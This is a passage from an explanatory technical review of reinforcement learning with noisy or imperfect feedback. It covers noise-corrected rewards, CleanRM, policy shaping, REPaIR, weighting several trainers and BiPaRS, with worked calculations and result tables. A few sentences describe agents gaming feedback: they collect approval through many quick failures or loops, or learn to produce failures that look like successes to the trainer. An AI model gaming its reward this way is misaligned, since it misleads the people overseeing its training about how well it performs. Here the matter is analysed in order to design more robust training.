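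*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) gives a version for rewards with several possible values, based on a table of how often each true value appears as each observed value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Narrower intervals reduce rounding error but make the table larger. A table for approval and disapproval has two error rates, while one for ratings from 1 to 10 has 90.

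The correction fixes the average reward but adds no information. The two corrected values are 1/J apart, which is 1.43 in the example and 10 when J is 0.1, so the random variation grows by the same factor as the signal. Errors in estimating J also matter more when J is small.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) applied the correction to an automated judge. Their agent operated desktop software by clicking and typing. The judge, a model that reads images and text, compared the final screenshot with the instruction and marked the task as done or not done. They used a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the judge's error rates for each operating system, and the rest for training.

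| Training | macOS test | Windows test | Linux test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did better in every comparison, but the size of the gains is puzzling. If each attempt ends with one label and the error rates never vary, the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this but note that scale can affect training in practice. The gains were only 1.4 to 2 points for one model trained on all three systems, compared with 1.4 to 8.5 for separate models, although the correction should matter most for the single model because the judge's error rates differ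 between systems. They report a single success rate for each version and no spread across runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The judge's uncorrected marks were useful even where the judge was poor. On Linux, it recognised about 48 per cent of successes and wrongly passed about 25 per cent of failures, so J was only about 0.23. Training on these marks still raised the success rate from 28.3 to 41.8 per cent, as expected if a positive J is enough for learning. Correction changed the marks of 1 and 0 to about 3.3 and −1.1.

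The case for correction is stronger when the designer adds human feedback to a task reward. In R + wF, the average difference in F between success and failure is J times what the designer intended, so a component with a weight of 1 and a J of 0.7 acts as if its weight were 0.7. Correction also matters when the agent can affect how many labels it receives. A trainer who approves of 20 per cent of failures and 90 per cent of successes gives an average of 2 points for ten quick failures but 0.9 for one success. After correction, the failures earn nothing on average.

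### Using a few clean labels

Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate a trainer's error rate. If a trainer approves of 60 per cent of a certain type of answer, it may be that 60 per cent of those answers are good and the trainer makes no mistakes. But the approval rate would also be 60 per cent if 70 per cent of the answers were good and the trainer mislabelled a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones. Checking some of the answers carefully would distinguish between the two cases.

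*CANDERE-COACH* uses labels collected before training to teach a classifier to identify unreliable feedback. During training, the classifier screens each approval or disapproval before it affects the policy, and the method relabels some of the feedback it flags. When feedback was limited, the screened agent outperformed Deep COACH, which learns from the raw feedback, and relabelling improved the results further. The method needs good initial labels. In a pole-balancing task where the initial labels were also noisy, the version without relabelling performed much worse because the errors had made its classifier less accurate.

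A single error rate per trainer is often too crude, because some judgements are harder than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give the example of a user who asks to move a meeting to 10 am. Almost everyone will reject a reply that offers 2 pm. But careful people may disagree about whether a reply that gives practical help is better than one that gives emotional support. Using the same error rate for both cases would overcorrect the easy label and undercorrect the hard one.

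CleanRM therefore trains a network to predict FP and FN separately for every answer. It uses these rates to estimate each answer's true label as (observed label − FP) / J, then compares the answers and their estimated labels with a small set of answers that have clean labels.

The comparison uses *optimal transport*, which matches the items in one collection to those in another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The difference between two answers combines how much their labels differ and how much a language model's representations of their content differ. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce the total difference, which brings a noisy label closer to the clean labels on similar answers. Matching by label alone could pair answers on unrelated subjects.

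Once it has the error rates, CleanRM trains the reward model with a corrected loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. If L₁ is the loss when the true label is 1 and L₀ is the loss when it is 0, then an observed 1 contributes

[(1 − FP) · L₁ − FN · L₀] / J

With the rates from the approval example, this is 1.14L₁ − 0.14L₀. The negative term offsets cases where a failure received approval or a success received disapproval. Pan and colleagues prove that the average corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels if J is positive for every answer and the error rates are right, though in practice the rates are estimates.

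The researchers tested CleanRM on three collections of rated answers from language models. They treated the original ratings as the truth, kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and used a program to corrupt the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in true labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always guessing the average.

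| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best earlier method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate error rates with a single rate for all answers, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. The program had made the error rates vary between answers, so this test favoured a method that looks for such variation. Some other methods also had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM, including one that reached 0.076 on HelpSteer, compared with CleanRM's 0.163. Still, a language model trained on CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a safety test, compared with 0.749 for the best earlier method and 0.665 without correction.

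The clean set could be small. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60 per cent of the clean labels, or around 3 per cent of the training data. CleanRM handles ratings of single answers, such as likes, and leaves preferences between two answers to future work.

### Noise in different kinds of feedback

The form of the feedback affects how much damage errors do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms on simulated robots and driving tasks. They were ratings from 1 to 10, preferences between two stretches of behaviour, demonstrations, corrections that improve on a particular attempt, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and preferences between two such groups. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from expert policies, then added noise at several levels.

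Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust to noise. Those trained on ratings or preferences lost more of their correlation with the true reward as noise increased. Demonstrations were less affected, but their correlation was low from the start. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mainly disturbs the closest pairs, which makes the model rely more on clearer differences.

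This ranking may not hold for people. The program scaled the noise differently for each form, so the same noise setting doesn't represent the same amount of human error for each. It also calculated each description from the average reward of a group of situations, which a person would have to estimate. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people is difficult. Correlation with the true reward was also a poor guide to agents' performance. In the humanoid task, demonstrations produced nearly expert behaviour despite a low correlation.

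### When wrong labels follow a pattern

Methods that look for inconsistent labels work best when errors occur at random, regardless of what the person was looking at. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) point out that most earlier work on detecting noise assumed errors of this kind. They propose tests in which the chance of an error depends on features of the behaviour or on how similar the two options are.

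A filter can miss a consistent bias. If a trainer always prefers long strides, even when they make a robot fall, the reward model learns to predict that preference. The biased labels then closely match the model's predictions, and an occasional correct label favouring a shorter stride looks wrong. A mild bias may do little harm. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with a simulated teacher that gave too much weight to the end of each stretch of behaviour. RIME scored 952 in two-legged walking, against 959 with a perfect teacher, but the biased teacher's preferences still mostly agreed with the true reward.

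Filters can also remove correct labels about rare situations. Suppose 10,000 labels compare faster and slower driving. Faster is better in 9,900 cases, and slower is better in the other 100, which involve a pedestrian. If people mislabel 5 per cent of each group, a filter that rejects every label against the faster option removes 495 wrong labels and 95 correct ones. The accuracy of the remaining labels rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, but they include no correct labels about pedestrians. Reversing the rejected labels, as RIME does in extreme cases, would teach the agent to drive fast towards pedestrians.

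Correcting for average error rates has a related weakness, because training changes which errors are common. Suppose a trainer approves of 90 per cent of successes, 10 per cent of ordinary failures and 95 per cent of failures that look like successes. If these lookalikes make up 1 per cent of failures at first, J is about 0.79, which seems safe. But with or without correction, a lookalike gets more reward on average than a real success, so the agent learns to produce more of them. Once nearly all its failures are lookalikes, J falls to about −0.05. A designer should therefore re-estimate the error rates during training, using the agent's latest behaviour.

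In the driving example, about one in six rejected labels was right, so checking a sample of them would reveal the problem. The sample should also include accepted labels, because checking only rejected ones would miss the trainer's preference for long strides. Someone other than the trainer should judge the labels. If most of the errors come from one person, the designer can instead lower the weight of all that person's labels.

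## Estimating how far to trust each teacher

To down-weight a person's labels by the right amount, the designer needs to estimate how reliable that person is. With one trainer, the estimate can be the probability that a judgement is right. With several, the designer can also use their disagreements and the agent's own results to judge whom to trust.

### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat approval as evidence about which action is best and never convert it into a reward. Their algorithm, Advise, describes the trainer with one number, C, the probability that a judgement is right. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a surplus Δ, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is

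P(right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If the surplus is 2 and C is 0.8, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If C is 0.6 instead, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability from new evidence. It assumes that an action is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone judges it. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same factor. The factor is 4 when C is 0.8 and 1.5 when C is 0.6. It is 1 when C is 0.5, so judgements at that level carry no information. A trainer with a C of 0.6 needs a surplus of about 7 approvals over disapprovals to match a surplus of 2 from a trainer with a C of 0.8. Below 0.5, approval counts against an action, so a trainer who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, if the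 designer knows the trainer's error rate.

Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has only one best action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Suppose an agent has four moves, one with a surplus of 2 and the others with no feedback. If C is 0.8, the odds are 16 to 1 to 1 to 1, and the approved move gets a probability of 16/19, or 0.84. If C is 0.6, its probability is 0.43.

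The agent multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy, which it learns from the task reward alone, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If its policy gives the approved move a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3, the combined probability of the approved move is 0.64 when C is 0.8. If further bad results lower the 0.1 to 0.01, the combined probability falls to 0.14. The agent can therefore overrule the trainer as it gains experience, without a schedule for reducing the weight of the feedback. Because the feedback never enters the reward, the agent cannot earn a bonus from it by going round in circles.

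The formula also assumes that the trainer's errors are independent. A trainer with a firm misconception makes the same mistake every time. At a C of 0.8, ten mistaken approvals multiply the odds by about a million, and the agent would need overwhelming evidence from the task reward to recover.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They compared it with two methods that convert feedback into points. Reward shaping adds the points to the task reward, and action biasing adds them to the agent's estimate of each action's value when the agent chooses what to do. In the table, 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible total reward over 300 episodes.

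| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, 80% right | Frogger, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In the last two columns, the teacher commented on only half of the agent's actions. Advise had the advantage of knowing the true C, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. In Pac-Man, action biasing with a setting of 1,000 points per judgement helped when the teacher was right 80 per cent of the time, but did far worse than no feedback when the teacher was right 55 per cent of the time.

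Points also need retuning when the task changes. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, but the other methods had almost no effect at their old settings. C describes the trainer, so it did not need retuning for the larger game.

Counting approvals for each state becomes impractical when the agent rarely sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that learns from noisy approvals to estimate whether an action is right. In simulations, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average across several settings.

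### Estimating C

The most direct way to estimate C is to check some of the trainer's judgements against careful answers. If 80 out of 100 are right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. That margin makes a large difference to C/(1 − C), which rises from 2.6 at C = 0.72 to 7.3 at C = 0.88.

Asking the trainer the same question twice gives an estimate without a set of careful answers to compare against. If each judgement is correct with probability C and errors are independent, two judgements agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². This is 0.68 whether C is 0.8 or 0.2, so agreement alone can't distinguish a trainer who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. If errors are not independent, a trainer who always repeats the same mistake would appear perfect. A third option is to compare the trainer's judgements with the policy that the agent learns from the task reward, which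 becomes a better standard as training proceeds. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during training to future work.

Setting C too high makes the agent too slow to reject bad advice. Suppose the designer sets C at 0.95 for a trainer whose true C is 0.8. A surplus of 2 then multiplies the odds by 361 instead of 16. In the four-move example, the agent whose experience gave the approved move a probability of 0.01 would choose it 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent at the correct setting.

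In the games, however, a high setting did no harm. When the true C was 0.8, setting it to 1 sped up learning, while setting it to 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Griffith and colleagues recommend overestimating C, but by as little as possible. They warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare and later judgements seldom cancel a mistake. Their recommendation is based on two small games and a teacher who made random errors. If a trainer comments rarely or may have misunderstood the task, a low setting is safer, because it mainly slows learning.

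### Reliability that depends on the situation

One value of C per trainer cannot describe someone who is reliable in some states and wrong in others. For example, a person who doesn't know the limits of a robot's joints may give good advice except near those limits. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Schaertl Short and Thomaz, 2020) uses the task reward to estimate how far to trust feedback on each action in each state.

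Their method, REPaIR, adds up the task reward at the end of each episode. For every action the agent took and the feedback on it, it stores the highest episode total so far. If B is the stored total for one action, and L and H are the lowest and highest of all the stored totals, then

trust in an approval = (B − L) / (H − L)

Trust in a disapproval is 1 minus this number. REPaIR keeps the feedback if trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower one, and ignores it in between.

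Suppose the stored totals range from −20 to 80, and the best episode that included a certain action scored 60. Approval of that action would have a trust of 0.8, and disapproval would have a trust of 0.2. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35, which the researchers used for policy shaping, the agent would keep the approval and ignore the disapproval. If the action's best episode had scored −20, the agent would turn an approval into a disapproval.

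Using the best total protects a good action from blame when the agent later makes a mistake in the same episode, but it also protects useless actions. A detour that loses one point can occur in a successful episode, so approval of the detour would earn high trust. In a task that involves chance, one lucky episode could also earn high trust for approval of a bad action.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulated sorting task in which the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Feedback was right in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong in the rest. They compared policy shaping with REPaIR at a C of 0.8 against policy shaping alone at ten values of C between 0.01 and 0.99.

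| States with correct feedback | Values of C at which REPaIR did better | No significant difference | Values of C at which REPaIR did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Setting C to match the actual quality of the feedback gave the best results, so REPaIR is most useful to a designer who doesn't know that quality. REPaIR outperformed an agent without feedback only when at least 60 per cent of states had correct feedback. The researchers also added REPaIR to two methods based on TAMER, and when feedback was perfect, it did worse than at least half of the fixed settings.

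A test on a physical robot was inconclusive. The robot learned to grasp a cup using feedback from camera software, which lost track of the cup when the gripper blocked the view. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

REPaIR depends on a correct task reward and on some early success. If the agent has only failed, H is the least bad failure, yet an approval of any action in that episode gets a trust of 1. The designer also has to choose the two thresholds for each task and learning algorithm.

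### Combining several trainers

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend policy shaping to a group in which each trainer has a separate C. The agent estimates all of these values during training:

1. It starts with its own policy's probability that each action is best.
2. It uses these probabilities to estimate how many of each trainer's judgements were right. An approval of an action with a 0.7 chance of being best counts as 0.7 of a right judgement and 0.3 of a wrong one.
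3. It updates each trainer's C from these counts.
4. It recalculates the probability that each action is best from its own policy and all the judgements, weighted by C, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose four trainers have C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their approvals multiply the odds by 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. If the best trainer approves of an action and the other three disapprove, the odds are 9/(4 × 1.5 × 0.43), or 3.5 to 1 in favour, whereas a majority vote would have rejected the action.

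The method starts from a *prior*, an assumption about each trainer before any feedback arrives. Erskine and colleagues used a prior equivalent to 90 right judgements and 10 wrong ones, which is generous to bad trainers. Even if the agent could tell exactly which judgements were right, a trainer with a true C of 0.3 would need to give about 200 judgements before the estimate fell to 0.5. Until then, that trainer's approvals would count in an action's favour.

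In a Pac-Man test, the researchers varied the true C from 0.8 down to 0.2. Agents that assumed 0.8 did poorly whenever that was wrong, while agents that estimated C did well throughout. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when it was correct, so a designer who knows a trainer's reliability should use that value.

After an episode, the agent also chooses which of its actions to request feedback on, picking those whose chance of being best is most uncertain given both the earlier feedback and its own experience. With four possible actions, a probability of 0.25 counts as the most uncertain, because each action would have that probability without any information. Ordinary entropy for a yes-or-no question would peak at 0.5, even though an action with that probability is already well ahead of the average alternative.

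Erskine and colleagues tested this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chose insulin doses. Five simulated trainers had C values from 0.3 to 0.9. The table gives the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
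| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 points. In simpler games, the choice mattered most when there were few routes to success. On a maze-like map, the area under the learning curve rose from 19.1 with random questions to 26.4 with chosen ones, but in a taxi game with many good routes it rose only from 209.2 to 209.8.

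These comparisons don't isolate the value of estimating reliability, because both groups of agents that received feedback estimated it. The simulated trainers also made independent errors at a constant rate, as the model assumes, but real trainers may share a misconception. Early in training, when the agent's own policy offers little evidence, their agreement would make them look reliable and a correct dissenter look unreliable.

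### Limits on what more sources can add

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove how much additional sources of feedback can help when each may be biased. Their setting has no separate task reward. In each of K episodes, M sources say whether they prefer the agent's behaviour to that of a fixed reference policy. *Regret* is the agent's total shortfall from the best possible policy over all episodes. The shortfall in one episode is the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the best policy's behaviour to the reference policy's, minus the same probability for the agent's behaviour.

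Each source may differ from the ideal judge by a total of at most ω, its budget, over the K episodes. If a source prefers the agent's behaviour with probability 0.65 and the ideal judge would do so with probability 0.6, that episode adds 0.05 to the source's total.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of at most about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about the larger of the two terms, so their bound has the best possible form. For 10,000 episodes, the upper bound gives:

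| Sources | Random-error term | Total with ω = 50 | Total with ω = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| 16 | 25 | 75 | 525 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 510 |

A budget of 50 allows each source an average bias of half a percentage point, and a budget of 500 allows 5 points. With the larger budget, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 reduces the total by only 7 per cent. Because the constants are omitted, these figures can be used to compare cases but not to predict the regret in any particular task. If the average bias does not shrink during training, ω grows in proportion to K, and no method can guarantee that the average shortfall per episode will approach zero.

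Treating the labels as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a method that pools all labels equally has a regret of at least about ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With 10,000 episodes and an ω of 50, the regret is at least about 5,000, instead of 60 to 100. The pooled method allows for random errors but not bias, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate and keep acting on it.

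Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes in which its estimate is uncertain. It doesn't do the same for individual sources, and its guarantee uses the same ω for all of them. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about bias in any group of teachers, but it doesn't show which teacher is biased.

### Learning which expert to trust from returns

Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018), use the agent's returns to compare individual experts. An expert can be a person with a rule of thumb or a model trained on a similar task. Each expert supplies a potential, which gives every state a score, and potential-based shaping turns these scores into rewards. Because the ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, the method treats an expert's score for a state as a prediction of the return from that state.

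A *Dirichlet distribution* represents the uncertainty about the experts' weights, which must add up to 1. It has one positive parameter for each expert. An expert's average weight is its parameter divided by the total, and a larger total means less uncertainty. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program averages the experts' potentials, using their average weights, to get a *pooled potential*.
2. The agent trains for one episode with potential-based rewards from the pooled potential.
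3. For each state in the episode, the program compares the return that followed with each expert's potential. It draws a bell curve centred on the potential, and the height of the curve at the observed return is the evidence for that expert. All the curves have the same width, which the program estimates from past returns.
4. The program updates the Dirichlet parameters from this evidence.

Suppose two experts have parameters (1, 1), so each has a weight of 0.5. The evidence from one return is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With bell curves of standard deviation 1, the first expert would have missed the return by about 0.76 and the second by about 1.66.

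If the program knew which expert deserved the credit, it would add 1 to that expert's parameter. The evidence gives the first expert a 75 per cent chance of deserving it, so the exact answer is a mixture of 75 per cent Dirichlet (2, 1) and 25 per cent Dirichlet (1, 2). The first expert's new average weight is

m = 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.583

and the second's is 0.417. If the two potentials in some state are 10 and 2, the pooled potential there rises from 6 to 6.67.

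Every further return would add more terms to the mixture, so the program replaces it with a single Dirichlet distribution. This has the same average weights and the same average squared weight, s, for one of the experts. For the first expert, s is 0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/6, or 0.417. The total of the new parameters is then

(m − s) / (s − m²) = (0.583 − 0.417) / (0.417 − 0.340) ≈ 2.18

Multiplying the total by the average weights gives parameters of about (1.27, 0.91). The total has risen only from 2 to 2.18. It would have risen to 3 if the evidence had settled which expert was right.

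### Results and a correction to the code

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method with three learning algorithms on two tasks. In the first task, an agent had to collect flags in the right order on a 5-by-5 grid. The five experts supplied the optimal values, a good hand-written estimate, zero everywhere, random numbers between −20 and 20, and the optimal values with their signs reversed. The combination gave most of its weight to the optimal expert and learned almost as quickly as an agent using that expert alone.

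In the second task, CartPole, the agent moved a cart to keep a pole upright. The experts were a trained network, a simple rule based on the pole's angle, zero, random numbers, and the trained network with its signs reversed. Combining them sped up learning here too. Gimelfarb and colleagues argue that the simple rule had an advantage over the trained network because the network's predictions were biased and noisy. They report that the learned weights were sensitive to such errors.

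A later correction to the code makes these results uncertain. In the notes to their software, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2018), in *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report fixing a "critical error" in which the program calculated the returns for updating the experts' weights in the wrong order. They also removed notebooks of outdated experiments. The order matters because the return from a state includes only the rewards that come after it. Without discounting, rewards of −1, −1 and 10 give returns of 8, 9 and 10, but adding them from the start would give −1, −2 and 8. The experts would then be weighted by how well they predicted incorrect returns. The researchers do not say in the notes whether the error affected the published graphs, so anyone relying on the method should repeat the experiments with the corrected code.

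Even without the error, the tests were narrow. One reviewer, in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts*, 2018), asked what would happen with nine bad experts and one good one, or with no good expert at all. The weights always add up to 1, so the method cannot reject every expert. Including an expert whose potential is zero everywhere partly solves this, because weight on that expert shrinks the pooled potential. Another reviewer pointed out that two experts might be useful in different parts of a task. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest extending the method with separate weights for different states or actions, which would need more memory.

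### Accurate predictions and useful guidance

The method gives more weight to experts who predict returns accurately, which is different from improving the policy. Suppose two experts' potentials differ by exactly 50 in every state, including the final one. Without discounting, the 50 cancels out of every shaping reward, so both experts guide the agent identically. But if the first predicts returns perfectly, the second misses every one by 50 and loses almost all its weight. In CartPole, the designers matched the simple rule to the scale of the returns. Its highest potential was 20, which is also the discounted return for balancing the pole forever, with 1 point per step and a γ of 0.95. A person who can say only that one state is better than another would not supply numbers on the right scale.

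The opposite mistake can happen when the agent is failing. Suppose an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge has almost never scored, so nearly all its returns are zero. An expert whose potential is zero everywhere predicts those returns almost perfectly but provides no guidance. An expert who knows the way to the first key assigns higher potentials along that route, and appears wrong because the agent hasn't yet earned the reward. The method would shift weight away from this second expert when the agent most needs their guidance.

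### Changing the potential during training

The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged assumes a fixed potential, but the pooled potential changes with the weights. Gimelfarb and colleagues cite a result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to changing potentials if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time when the agent arrived in state s and t′ is the time when it arrived in s′. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state must be the same number that it loses on leaving.

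Suppose the pooled potential of a state is 6 when the agent enters it, and an update raises it to 6.67 before the agent leaves. If the program then subtracts 6.67, the intermediate terms no longer cancel, and 0.67 points are left over. These remainders can differ between routes and so change which route is best. To make the terms cancel, the program should store the potential on arrival and subtract that number at the next step. The potential at the end of an episode must also be the same for every policy, usually zero.

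Gimelfarb and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the weights only between episodes, so the pooled potential stays constant within each episode. They note that updating after every step is possible with the necessary care.

Even then, the agent's value estimates can be temporarily out of date. With potential-based shaping, the agent learns each action's return minus the potential of the current state. Suppose action A has a return of 10 and action B has a return of 12. The agent tries A while the state's potential is 6, which gives an estimate of 4. A change in the weights then raises the potential to 9, and the agent tries B, which gives an estimate of 3. The agent will prefer A until it tries A again and lowers that estimate to 1. It therefore has to keep exploring after the weights change, and a large change late in training may leave too little time to correct its estimates.

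Agents that learn from stored experience can make a similar error by mixing shaping rewards from old and new potentials. They can avoid this by storing only the task rewards and recalculating both terms of each shaping reward from the current potential.

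## Learning the weights from the task reward

An expert can predict returns accurately without improving the agent's policy, so prediction accuracy is an indirect way to judge guidance. A more direct test is to change a component's weight slightly, let the agent learn from the new mixture and check whether it earns more task reward. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a training method called BiPaRS (bi-level optimisation of parameterised reward shaping).

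Bahrpeyma traces the two-level approach back to Sorg and colleagues, who in 2010 used gradient ascent to adjust the parameters of a reward function. Hu and colleagues' method, BiPaRS, applies the approach to feedback that the designer already has. Gimelfarb and colleagues' earlier mixture of experts also weighted several supplied rewards, but it assumed that all of them helped and made the weights add up to 1. BiPaRS does neither, so it can reject every component.

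### Two objectives

BiPaRS replaces the fixed weight w with a *weight function* w_φ(s, a), a network with parameters φ that can give a different weight to the feedback in every state and for every action. The policy has its own parameters, θ. The method solves one problem inside another:

- Inner problem: choose θ to maximise E[R(s, a) + w_φ(s, a)F(s, a)].
- Outer problem: choose φ to maximise E[R(s, a)] under the policy that the inner problem produces.

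The averages are over the states and actions the agent encounters when following the policy. The outer problem does not include F, so a larger weight improves the outer score only if it leads to behaviour that earns more task reward.

Solving the inner problem completely would take a full training run for each φ. BiPaRS instead updates the policy with φ fixed, runs the new policy to collect task rewards, updates φ, and repeats.

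Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the outer objective, J, is

∇_φ J = E[∇_φ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a)]

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected task return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The first factor measures how a change in the weights would change the action's probability. The formula therefore favours weight changes that make actions with high task returns more likely. The agent can estimate Q from its task rewards in the usual way, but the first factor is harder to compute because the weights affect the policy only through training.

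### One update by hand

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions. The task gives a reward of 1 for the first action, and a human trainer gives feedback of 1 for the second. The agent picks the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so both actions are equally likely at first. The feedback weight w and the policy's step size are both 1.

The expected training reward is p + w(1 − p). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − w), so the policy update gives

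θ′ = 0 + 0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0

The two rewards cancel, and under naive shaping the agent would stay at even odds for ever. But a slightly lower weight would have let the task reward win. The *meta-gradient* measures this effect by following the weight's influence through the policy update:

1. Raising w by a small amount lowers θ′ by 0.25 times that amount.
2. Raising θ′ by a small amount raises p, which is also the expected task reward, by 0.25 times that amount.
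3. The meta-gradient is the product, 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625.

With a step size of 4 for the weight, w falls from 1 to 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. The rewards no longer cancel at the next policy update, and the agent starts to prefer the first action.

| Round | Probability of the first action | Weight after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.01 |
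| 5 | 65% | −0.21 |

For a single weight, the meta-gradient is the policy's step size multiplied by g_R(θ′) · g_F(θ), the dot product of the task gradient after the update and the component's gradient before it. It is closely related to the cosine test of Du and colleagues, which compares the two gradients at the same point. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the two methods even more similar by using the task gradient from before the update, an approximation that assumes the gradient changes little over one policy step. The main difference is that the cosine rule switches a component on or off at each step, whereas a learned weight accumulates evidence over many steps.

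### Three ways to estimate the effect of a weight

Hu and colleagues propose three approximations. In the table, N is the number of samples in a batch, n is the number of policy parameters and m is the number of parameters in the weight function.

| Method | How it connects the weights to the policy | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | Through an extra input to the policy network | m |
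| Meta-gradient | Through the latest policy update | N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient | Through all the policy updates so far | Nn³ |

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the current weights along with the state, so the program can directly calculate how the action probabilities respond to the weights. This takes little computation, but it measures how the existing network reacts to a different weight, which may not match how training with that weight would change the network.

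As in the worked example, the *meta-gradient* method differentiates the latest policy update and treats the policy's earlier parameters as fixed. For each sample, it adds up the discounted feedback that followed, because the weight on later feedback also affects how good the action looked. A direct calculation would need a table of n × m numbers for every sample. Hu and colleagues avoid building this table by multiplying in a different order, which reduces the work per sample by a factor of about 5,000 when each network has 10,000 parameters.

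The *incremental* method accounts for the effect of earlier weights on the earlier policy. In the second round of the example, the ordinary method calculates that θ falls by 0.25 for each unit of weight. The incremental method adds the 0.25 from the first round, for a total of 0.5, and so lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 instead of 0.50. In general, carrying earlier effects forward requires second derivatives of the policy, which is why the method needs so much computation. Hu and colleagues suggest approximating these derivatives, leaving them out, or using a small policy network.

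### Helpful, harmful and random feedback

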